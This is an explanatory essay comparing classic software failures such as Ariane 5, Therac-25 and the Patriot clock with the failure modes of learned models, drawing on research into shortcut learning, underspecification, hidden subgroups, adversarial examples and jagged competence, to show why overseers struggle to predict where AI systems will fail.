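The explanation is still provisional. The NTSB text lists the design of the computer's software only as a "possible contributing factor", and the European regulator, EASA, used the same words about the computer's malfunction in a directive it proposed in 2026. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the drop probably occurred while control was switching from one flight-control computer to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reported that experts disagree about whether radiation or the switchover was the root cause. The regulators could act without settling this because airlines could go back to an earlier version of the software.

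### Edges that users could not see

In all these cases, users had good reason to expect the system to work. Ariane 5 was on its planned course, the Tyler operator was correcting a typing error, and the A320 was cruising in clear weather. Because these situations were well inside each system's apparent domain, the common contrast between failure at the edge of a domain and failure in its interior does not hold, even for control software with a narrow task, such as Ariane's.

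Most of these failures did have a clear boundary, however, in a variable that users were not watching. Ariane's software failed when a number passed 32,767, and the Patriot's failed after about 20 hours. The Therac-25's editing fault could occur only if the operator corrected an entry within about 8 seconds. The dangerous cases look scattered among safe ones when treatments are described by dose and body part, but they form a simple region once typing speed is taken into account. The Yakima fault is an extreme example. It could occur only at a single value of a hidden counter, so its timing would have looked random to an operator.

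People with access to the code could sometimes have found these boundaries in advance. The Ariane engineers listed the risky conversion, and the Army had the figures it needed to calculate the Patriot's limit, but they misjudged how fast the rocket would fly and how long the Patriot battery would run. The Therac-25 and CrowdStrike errors were harder to anticipate from outside, because users would have needed to know the order of internal tasks or that an item was missing from a list. Long periods of successful use did not reveal these errors to them. The earlier CrowdStrike rules had all worked, but none had used the 21st field.

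These systems were much easier to understand after they had failed. Hager could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and the GAO's auditors confirmed the Patriot error by checking the arithmetic. Because the causes could be described briefly, engineers could also fix a whole class of failures at once. AECL corrected the Yakima fault by giving the counter variable a fixed non-zero value, so the software could no longer skip the check for any patient. If a learned system's failures have no comparably short description, its developers cannot remove them this way.

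This evidence probably makes software failures look more traceable than they are, because famous cases tend to be the ones that investigators solved. Even their records are incomplete. Leveson and Turner found well-supported causes for only three of the six Therac-25 overdoses, the two at Tyler and the second at Yakima. They considered it impossible to determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three. The investigators also needed some luck. The Tyler operator remembered exactly what she had done. The Ariane investigators had to recover the two reference units from debris scattered over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna, and one unit held information that the rocket had not transmitted.

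### Single bugs or the design of the system

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who specialises in software safety, has long argued that searching for a faulty line of code misses most of the problem. Leveson and Turner argue that almost any complex program will behave unexpectedly under some conditions, so removing one bug leaves others. They write that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as an omitted condition or a mishandled system state.

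On this view, safety depends on the whole system, not the software alone. A program that is safe in one machine may be dangerous in another, as the Therac-20 and Therac-25 showed. Leveson and Turner therefore reject the assumption that reused software is safer because it has already been used extensively. They recommend that designers keep software simple, record its internal actions so that investigators can trace errors, and never let a single software error cause a catastrophe. AECL had left the Therac-25 open to such an error by removing hardware interlocks and making the software solely responsible for some protections.

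The explosion of Ariane 5, three years after this argument was published, fits it closely. The supplier of the rocket's reference units followed the specification, which required a unit to shut down after any exception. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" and recommended that such units keep sending their best available data. Similarly, the Patriot's time conversion was accurate enough for the few hours of operation that its designers had assumed.

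The CrowdStrike failure supports Leveson's view less clearly, because the mismatch between 20 and 21 fields was an ordinary programming mistake that one automatic check would have caught. A defender could answer that the lack of that check, and of a staged release, was a fault in the wider system. But if every bug counts as evidence of a missing safeguard, no accident could count against the theory. Leveson and Turner also give no figures for their statement that most accidents come from requirements. Their prediction that the same bug will do less harm in a better-designed system is better supported, because it can be tested directly by comparing the two Therac machines.

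The second Yakima accident supports the same prediction. A different bug caused it, nine months after the overdoses at Tyler, but an AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it if the company had already installed them. These changes included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software did. Ed Miller of the FDA later wrote that even after an extensive review, the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but it was confident that the added protections would prevent another catastrophe. Overseers therefore had much better grounds for predicting how much harm the next software error could do, even though they still could not predict where it would occur.

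## Why do learned systems fail on inputs that look ordinary?

Investigators traced the loss of Ariane 5 to one number conversion and one rule in a specification. This was possible because people write each branch of a program to meet some requirement, even if the requirement is wrong, and engineers can follow a bad output back to the lines that produced it. A neural network also runs on written code, but this code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it runs the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and nobody chose any single weight to meet a requirement.

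Training sets the weights. Developers collect examples with known answers, measure the model's error on each with a formula called the loss, and repeatedly adjust the weights to lower the average. They then test the model on examples that they set aside at random from the same collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training lowers as

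risk of *f* = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over examples (*x*, *y*) from the training distribution

where *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and ℓ the loss. Two models with the same risk are equally good by this measure, however differently they treat inputs that are rare or absent in the data.

Even a model with two adjustable numbers can fit its training data equally well with different values that lead to different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early data determine this difference but neither number separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Both versions fit the early data, but at the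 peak of the outbreak, the first has 30% of the population infected at once and the second has under 5%. Which version training produces depends on an arbitrary starting value. Many modern networks have more weights than training examples, so the data leave far more undetermined.

### Cows, camels and a 98% score

Suppose developers train a classifier on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. In these photographs, 490 cows stand on grass and 10 on sand, while 490 camels stand on sand and 10 on grass. One possible rule labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel. Another rule uses the animal's shape and mislabels 3% of photographs, whatever the background.

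| Group | Photographs | Errors, background rule | Errors, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 490 | 0 | about 15 |
| Camels on sand | 490 | 0 | about 15 |
| Cows on sand | 10 | 10 | about 0 |
| Camels on grass | 10 | 10 | about 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (98% right) | 30 (97% right) |

Training favours the background rule because it has the lower average error, even though it gets all 20 exceptions wrong. It would also score about 98% on a random test set, which would contain about the same share of exceptions. The shape rule would have the lower error only if exceptions made up more than 3% of the photographs. Even a perfect shape rule would classify only 20 more photographs in 1,000 correctly, and that gain may be too small for training to favour it if shape is harder to learn. A large model could also score 100% in training by using the background for most photographs and memorising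 the 20 exceptions, but it would still label a new cow on sand as a camel.

A person would see an ordinary cow in that photograph. The inputs that cause failures form a simple region once someone knows which variable matters, as with the Therac-25's editing fault. An engineer could find the Therac-25's variable by reading the code, but nobody wrote down the rule about backgrounds.

### Shortcut learning

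Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would still work. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. At least three rules therefore fitted these images, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels.

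The network did well on new images with the same layout, but when the positions changed, it did no better than random guessing, so it had learned to classify the images by position. Most people would have used shape, but position worked just as well on the training images. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

Networks tend to rely on easy cues because standard training favours simple functions, and once one cue separates the examples, the usual loss does little to make a network learn others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and how common pneumonia was there. They also suggest that shortcuts partly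 explain adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an input alters the answer.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in large language models. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. The version with 13 billion parameters (weights) scored 94% on the original wording, but 40% when the same facts were put into another subject's pattern. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, it still scored 93%, even though the meaning had changed. The 1-billion-parameter version did much the same, so the larger model was no less vulnerable. Results were more mixed for models the researchers had not trained themselves. When the pattern came from another subject, an OLMo-2 model fell from 85% to 48% on judging the sentiment of messages,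 while Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81% on a test of logical relations between sentences.

Shortcuts can also change an agent's actions with little effect on the accuracy of its answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which do not. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question. When they later put the tag on school-level mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40% of them, compared with 1% without the tag. Its accuracy barely changed, from 84% to 83%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem. The effect appeared for search, which the agent had learned to use well, but not for the programming tool, which it had not. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

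A common shortcut in models that handle images is to answer from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions from six standard image tests without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

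These results show that the tests contain cues that can replace the image, but not that a model ignores an image when it has one. *ASTERISM* (2026) comes closer to showing this. On questions that require several images, it compares a model's wrong answers with the answers the model gave when it saw only one of the images. For three models, 75–84% of the wrong answers matched, against an estimated 47–53% by chance. Reliance on such shortcuts varies by task and model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images hardly changed scores on some tasks but lowered scores on others by up to 60 percentage points. In *Chimera* (2025), which compared 15 models, the larger ones relied somewhat less on cues in the wording.

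### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. To detect the problem, researchers repeat the training with a change that should not matter, usually a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then stress-test the resulting models on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

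D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary images, the copies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, where the copies scored almost the same, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time on average.

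The team found similar differences in models designed for hospitals. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The team also altered the time of day and the selection of laboratory tests in the records that another model used to predict kidney injury. Many of the model's decisions changed, and two copies with different random seeds mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

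Yang and Park (2026) looked for the cause of such differences in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then trained each model further to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were in the rest of the world. The models' losses after the first stage were within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on angles that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that failed on mixed angles often scored highly on the familiar kind, so accuracy on familiar examples did not show which models would do well on mixed ones.

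Yang and Park then trained two of the poor models to copy a good model's internal representation of the cities. Their accuracy on mixed angles rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs did not improve their accuracy, even though their outputs became more like the good model's. The important difference was therefore inside the models, where an ordinary test of their answers would not reveal it. The researchers repeated the copying result in two language models, but the larger had only 410 million parameters.

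There is some evidence that language models trained with different random seeds often turn out similar. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 training runs, found highly consistent training dynamics with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones. Larger models may therefore agree more on everyday text but still differ on unusual inputs. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than commercial chatbots, because training large models repeatedly is expensive.

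### Hidden subgroups

A medical label such as "lung cancer" covers several diseases that look different on a scan. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when a model does badly on a subgroup that the labels do not identify. It measures performance partly with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

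One model detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The model was worse at finding untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

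The same team re-examined a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90% of subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the cases. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because there were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the detector missed about four. The drain was a shortcut and also marked a subgroup, but the subtle fractures suggest that a model can do badly on a subgroup simply because the cases are rare or hard to see.

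Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. Auditors can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may miss rare ones. A program can group cases by the model's internal features. In the chest X-rays, this third method produced a high-error group in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. It did not usefully separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

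Recent papers treat the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical models fail do not always match the patient information that developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that audits by recorded category also miss failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image itself. It adds that automatic grouping may miss them too, because training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, and their internal features may therefore not record it.

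### Is this only distribution shift?

A model trained mostly on cows on grass can fail on cows on sand without any distribution shift. The 20 exceptions were in the training data, and a random test set would contain more of them, which the background rule would also get wrong. The chest X-ray model likewise failed on patients without drains in an ordinary test set, where they made up a fifth of the collapsed-lung cases.

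Yang and colleagues tested directly how many exceptions are enough. Their tag was a request for the answer in a set format, and they varied the share of tagged training questions that were paired with web search. They then measured how much the tag increased searching on difficult mathematics problems.

| Tagged training questions that broke the pattern | Increase in needless searches (percentage points) |
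|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7 |
| 10% | 12.1 |
| 20% | 11.7 |
| 30% | 0.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The shortcut weakened but persisted with 10% or 20% exceptions, and largely disappeared at 30%. The researchers do not know whether the same threshold applies to other tags or larger training runs.

The objection is stronger for other experiments. The star-and-moon network had no exceptions to learn from, and it failed only when the researchers changed the positions. The new retinal camera and the mixed-region angles also involved shifts. Even in these cases, shift alone does not explain why models with the same training data behave so differently on the same new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues mainly argue that if a mismatch between training and use were the whole cause, identically trained models should show the same defects.

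In the failure-rate formula, a shift changes P(x), how often each input occurs, but not F(x), whether the model fails on that input, which training has already determined. If half of all cows and camels stood on the "wrong" background, the background rule's failure rate would rise from 2% to 50% without any change to the model. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might not go off for a cow on sand, because the training data contained some cows on sand.

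### Working without a written envelope

Developers accept these problems because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, people mostly cannot formalise what they want from a complex task such as recognising objects. Learning from examples instead can greatly improve performance. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), error on a standard image-recognition test fell from 26% with traditional methods to under 3% with deep learning. The report also describes a learned drone controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it once the track changed slightly.

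Without a written envelope, testers have no stated limit to test, and no display can show how close the system is to one. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around learned models, describes a hypothetical train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users. It recommends treating any learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do little harm.

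The maker can still write an envelope for the whole product, with limits on cameras, lighting or weather. This helps with conditions that people can name in advance, but a clear daylight photograph of a cow on sand would fall inside almost any envelope for a cow detector. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend that developers specify the behaviours an application needs and test for each one. For example, developers might require that the background not change the answer.

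Such requirements need not reduce accuracy. The kidney-injury model predicted just as well on the ordinary test after the researchers removed the time of day from its inputs. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models that rated image quality also received a text hint. If the hint had matched the right rating in training, reversing it cut the correlation between the models' rankings and people's from 0.88 to about zero. For models trained with hints unrelated to the rating, the correlation stayed above 0.81 whatever the hint. Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the needless searches by penalising them during training. In all three cases, the researchers knew which cue to look for, and in the last two they had added it themselves.

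## Does success on one case predict success on a similar one?

An overseer can test only a tiny part of a large input space, and has to assume that most untested cases will turn out like similar tested ones. This assumption often holds for conventional software, because the inputs that make a program fail tend to be close together. It is less reliable for learned systems, partly because two cases that look alike to a person can be very different inputs to a model.

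### Blocks, strips and points

*Distributing test cases more evenly in adaptive random testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008) describes two early studies of which inputs make programs fail. Ammann and Knight examined programs that decide whether to launch a missile, and found that the failure regions were continuous at the resolution they used. Bishop studied faulty programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. All the failures he detected lay in connected regions, which he called "blob defects".

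Chan and colleagues later divided failure patterns into blocks, strips and points. A block pattern is one or a few compact regions, a strip is long and narrow, and a point pattern consists of isolated inputs or tiny regions scattered over the input space. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that blocks and strips are more common than points.

These shapes follow from how people write programs. A condition in the code sends a range of inputs down one path, so a mistake in the condition misdirects a whole range. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives an example with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 10. The programmer writes "*x* + *y* > 3" instead of "*x* + *y* > 4". The program then fails whenever the sum is above 3 but no higher than 4, a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the input space. It fails when *x* is 1.7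 and *y* is 1.8, and on every other input within about 0.35 of that point.

Because of the same regularity, a program that has passed with both inputs at 2.2 will probably pass with both at 2.1, so the second test adds little information. A tester learns more by trying inputs far from those already tested. Adaptive random testing applies this idea. The tester runs one random input, then generates ten random candidates and measures how far each is from the nearest input already tested. The tester runs the candidate with the greatest distance, then repeats the process with new candidates until the program fails.

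Chen, Leung and Mak compared this method with ordinary random testing on 12 small numerical programs, in which they had planted errors that affected between 0.03% and 0.18% of inputs. On nine of the programs, the adaptive method needed 34–52% fewer tests on average to find the first failure. In the best case, the average fell from 1,431 tests to 686. It needed 11% fewer tests on another program and less than 2% fewer on the last two.

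The method helps little when failures form a point pattern, because a passing test then gives almost no information about where to look next. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) includes an example of a short, ordinary program that behaves this way. The Yakima fault in the Therac-25 is another example, because the software skipped its safety check at only one value in 256. Choosing tests that are far apart also pushes them towards the edges of the input space, and Chen, Kuo and Liu found that this bias gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

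Distance is also useful only if testers measure it in the variables that matter, such as typing speed for the Therac-25's editing fault.

Many faults cause failures only under special conditions, and *Data Diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1986) proposed a safeguard based on this. If a program can take the same information in several logically equivalent forms, a system can run the program on several of them and take a vote among the results, in the hope that most of the forms don't trigger the fault.

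### How a tiny change can flip a classifier

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total score is above zero. Someone who wants to raise the score can increase every number that has a positive weight and decrease every number that has a negative one. All the small effects then add up in the same direction:

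change in score = *e* × *m* × *n*

Here *e* is the size of the change to each number, *m* is the average size of the weights (ignoring their signs), and *n* is the number of inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is hard to see. With an average weight size of 0.01 and 150,528 inputs, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, as is usual, a move from −7.5 to 7.5 raises the probability of "cat" from under 0.1% to over 99.9%.

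If the changes go up or down at random instead, most of them cancel out. The typical effect is then *e* × *m* × √*n*, assuming weights of equal size.

| Number of inputs | Change in score, directions chosen to add up | Typical change in score, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 150,528 | 15 | 0.04 |

A classifier gives the same answer for almost every image close to a given photograph, but there is nearly always a close one that it classifies differently. A tester who adds random noise to photographs could therefore conclude that the classifier is very stable, even though an attacker who knows its weights can change its answer with noise of the same size. Images deliberately altered to change the classifier's answer are called adversarial examples.

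A neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions, and although it is not a linear formula, many networks respond to very small changes in a nearly linear way. The derivation also doesn't depend on training. A person who wrote a formula with 150,528 small weights by hand would create the same weakness. An autopilot with a dozen sensor readings is much less exposed to it, whether its makers programmed or trained it. This difference between learned systems and control automation therefore comes more from the number of inputs than from learning.

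### Do a network's failures cluster?

*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) examines how small changes to an input affect the classifier's answer. The classifier is a neural network that processes timed pulses. For 100 inputs, the researchers tested every variant with a pulse shifted to an adjacent time step, 725,070 variants in all. Only 3.56% of the variants changed the classifier's answer, but that is an average of about 260 per input.

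About 20% of these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, 35% corrected a wrong answer, and 45% replaced one wrong answer with another. The gap between the classifier's top two scores was related to how easily the answer changed but did not fully determine it, so an overseer could not identify all the fragile cases from that gap alone.

Findings about other networks are mixed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites an argument that adversarial inputs are pervasive, while the natural inputs that a network gets wrong are sparse and hard to find. The paper adds that many wrong answers share a cause, so it groups similar errors before counting faults. In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) assume that failures concentrate where small changes alter the answer, and they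 direct their search there. They also note that a network will classify any input in the right format, even one that makes no sense, instead of crashing.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) found that large errors cluster to some extent in world models, which are learned systems that predict how an environment will change. New starting conditions close to one with large prediction errors also had larger errors than conditions close to a random one. But in another environment, changing only the starting position raised the average error from 13 pixels to 89. The researchers searched for bad cases, so their results don't show how common such cases are in use.

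Part of the disagreement is about what "close" means. Two photographs of cows on beaches may differ in nearly every pixel, but they are close for a classifier that relies on backgrounds, and it will get both wrong. Failures that look scattered by pixel distance can therefore cluster when testers compare images by the features the classifier relies on.

Some testing tools search for such features. *DeepHyperion* (2021) sorts test inputs into a grid by chosen features and estimates how likely the network is to fail in each cell. A cell with a high failure rate gives an overseer something close to a failure region, but somebody must choose the features. *TopoMap* (2025) notes that earlier studies of faults in deep-learning systems had not tried to describe the input regions that trigger them. Researchers had already described such regions for some conventional programs in the 1980s.

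### Easy questions and hard ones

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones of the same kind. A student who can add ten-digit numbers, for example, can almost certainly add three-digit ones. Learned systems can succeed on a harder case but fail on an easier or nearly identical one. This is called non-monotonic competence, or "jaggedness".

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models answered questions about addition, anagrams, geography and science, and did practical tasks such as reformatting information. The researchers rated each question from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail on it. They asked every question in 15 wordings.

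The models generally got fewer answers right as the questions became harder for people, so human difficulty predicted success on average. But the models were rarely reliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the lowest difficulty level, after allowing for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions, although it was almost perfect on easier science questions. The models also did not reliably decline to answer the hardest questions, so users could not count on them to avoid wrong answers there either.

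Zhou and colleagues then asked people to check the models' answers. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only problems on which both the models and the people checking them made few errors. These results are dated, since the models are from 2020 to 2023. The study also excluded models that used external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Most participants were not experts, which also affects what the study counted as difficult.

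A model can show a few striking examples of jaggedness even when difficulty is a good guide to how often it fails. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. If someone picks one of each at random, the model will fail the easy question and solve the hard one about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.60). The opposite will happen 38% of the time. Among 10,000 such pairs, there would be about 300 surprising reversals. An overseer can still use difficulty to estimate failure rates, but can't exempt the easy questions from checking.

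Later studies found weaker links between human and model difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared the words that people and models missed in 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. The human results came from 10,000 players per puzzle. The rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would mean that the words had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

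Between 83% and 91% of players found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed them 94–98% of the time. The models certainly had "data" in their vocabulary. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models rely too much on typical letter patterns. However, the players could use hints, and the models had to list as many words as possible, so a model that left out a word might still have produced it if asked more directly.

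Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short answers. A question's difficulty for human graders had no observable effect on how well the models graded it, and some of the questions that were easiest for people to grade were among the hardest for the models. But all the results came from the same ten questions, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

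Language models appear to contain information about how difficult humans find a problem, even when this doesn't match the models' own performance. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple formulas to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. Their best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on human results in competition mathematics, compared with 0.58 for ratings based on language models' results in school mathematics. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so the source of the ratings may not explain the whole gap.

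### Changes in wording and set-up

Rewording a question barely changes how hard it is for a person. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were generally less sensitive to wording than earlier models, but their performance still varied with wording at some difficulty levels. Some wordings improved results on hard questions but worsened them on easy ones. A user who chose a wording because it worked on hard questions could therefore get more errors on easy ones.

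Hardy gives an example in which ChatGPT graded the same essay twice. It gave the essay one point out of two when the student was described as "White" and none when the student was described as "Black". This is only one pair of responses, so random variation could explain some or all of the difference. Even an identical request can succeed on one run and fail on another. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure allows for this, and *Beyond accuracy* found it in models that wrote or managed assessments.

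The settings a model runs under also affect how well it does. In the Spelling Bee study, Tuck and Verma limited how much reasoning some models could write out before answering. When the limit rose from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family rose from 0.06 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse when allowed more reasoning. A company that saw only the 30-billion-parameter model's higher score and then ran it with the lower limit could badly underestimate its failure rate. Anyone reporting test results for a learned system therefore needs to specify the settings as well as the model.

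Even the best models of early 2026 had some surprising weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed counting objects in images, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models to build a web application for practising simple chess endings. The models could write a working board with movable pieces, but they often supplied illegal positions, which they could have checked with a chess library that the application already used.

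Mineault and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data. Text and code record what people produce but rarely how they monitor their own work, so models are trained on few examples of people noticing that a plan has gone wrong. If this is right, overseers can expect more failures on tasks that depend on skills people seldom write down. They could use this to choose which kinds of task to test, but not to identify which chess positions were illegal. Developers may also fix particular weaknesses quickly, and Mineault and colleagues expected that their own example might soon stop working.

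### Gans's model of uneven reliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans explains mathematically why better average performance can still leave users with unpleasant surprises. He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that changes along the line as a random walk (technically, Brownian motion), so the answers to distant tasks usually differ more than the answers to close ones.

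The AI system has the exact answer at certain points, which are scattered at random along the line. For any task between two of these points, it makes the best possible estimate by drawing a straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is

error = (distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right) ÷ length of the gap

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points, where it is 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and 2 for a gap of length 8. Averaged over a whole gap, the error is one-sixth of the gap's length.

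Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap a user typically falls in is twice as long as the average gap.

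This can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a user gains 1 from a perfect answer, loses 1 for each unit of squared error, and gets 0 without the tool. On a test with one question from each span of the bridge, the average squared error would be 0.83, which implies a gain of 0.17 per task. But if the user's tasks were spread evenly along the bridge, the average would be 1.13, and the user would lose 0.13 per task.

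A map of the gaps would make this harmful tool useful, even though its answers would stay the same. Using the tool only on the short spans would gain the user an average of 0.13 per task, counting tasks done without it as 0. Also using it within about 1.2 metres of each end of the long spans would raise the average gain to 0.24. Gans calls the ability to see where a tool is reliable "calibration", a broader use of the word than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. It is a form of location predictability.

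Gans represents larger models and more training data as a higher density of known points. If the density doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average error halves. The user now gains from the tool even without a map. But the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and contain 80% of the tasks, so reliability is just as uneven in relative terms. Developers can reduce the unevenness by adding data where the gaps are longest. With the same number of known points, perfectly even spacing would halve the expected error compared with random spacing.

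These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If users mostly ask about common subjects, and training data is also densest there, they will encounter fewer long gaps than Gans's model implies. Gans derives the results mathematically and does not measure the gaps in a real system.

Two other features make the model more orderly than real networks. Adding a known point never increases the expected error on any task, whereas D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a network with a different random seed changed many individual answers. The error also varies smoothly along the line, so reliability is almost the same on two nearly identical tasks. Gans's model can explain why a system succeeds on one legal question and fails on another that seems related, but not why a few extra spaces would change an answer, unless those spaces move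 the task much further along the line than a person would expect.

### Is human competence any smoother?

Most claims about jaggedness use "easy" to mean easy for people, but the same things need not be easy for a machine. A pocket calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers but can't tell a cow from a camel. Nobody finds this alarming, because its uses are narrow and its limits are obvious. Tuck and Verma found that small models' success fell by a factor of up to 71 between short and long words, while people's fell by a factor of 1.3. Models and people may each have a consistent order of difficulty, but in different tasks and for different reasons.

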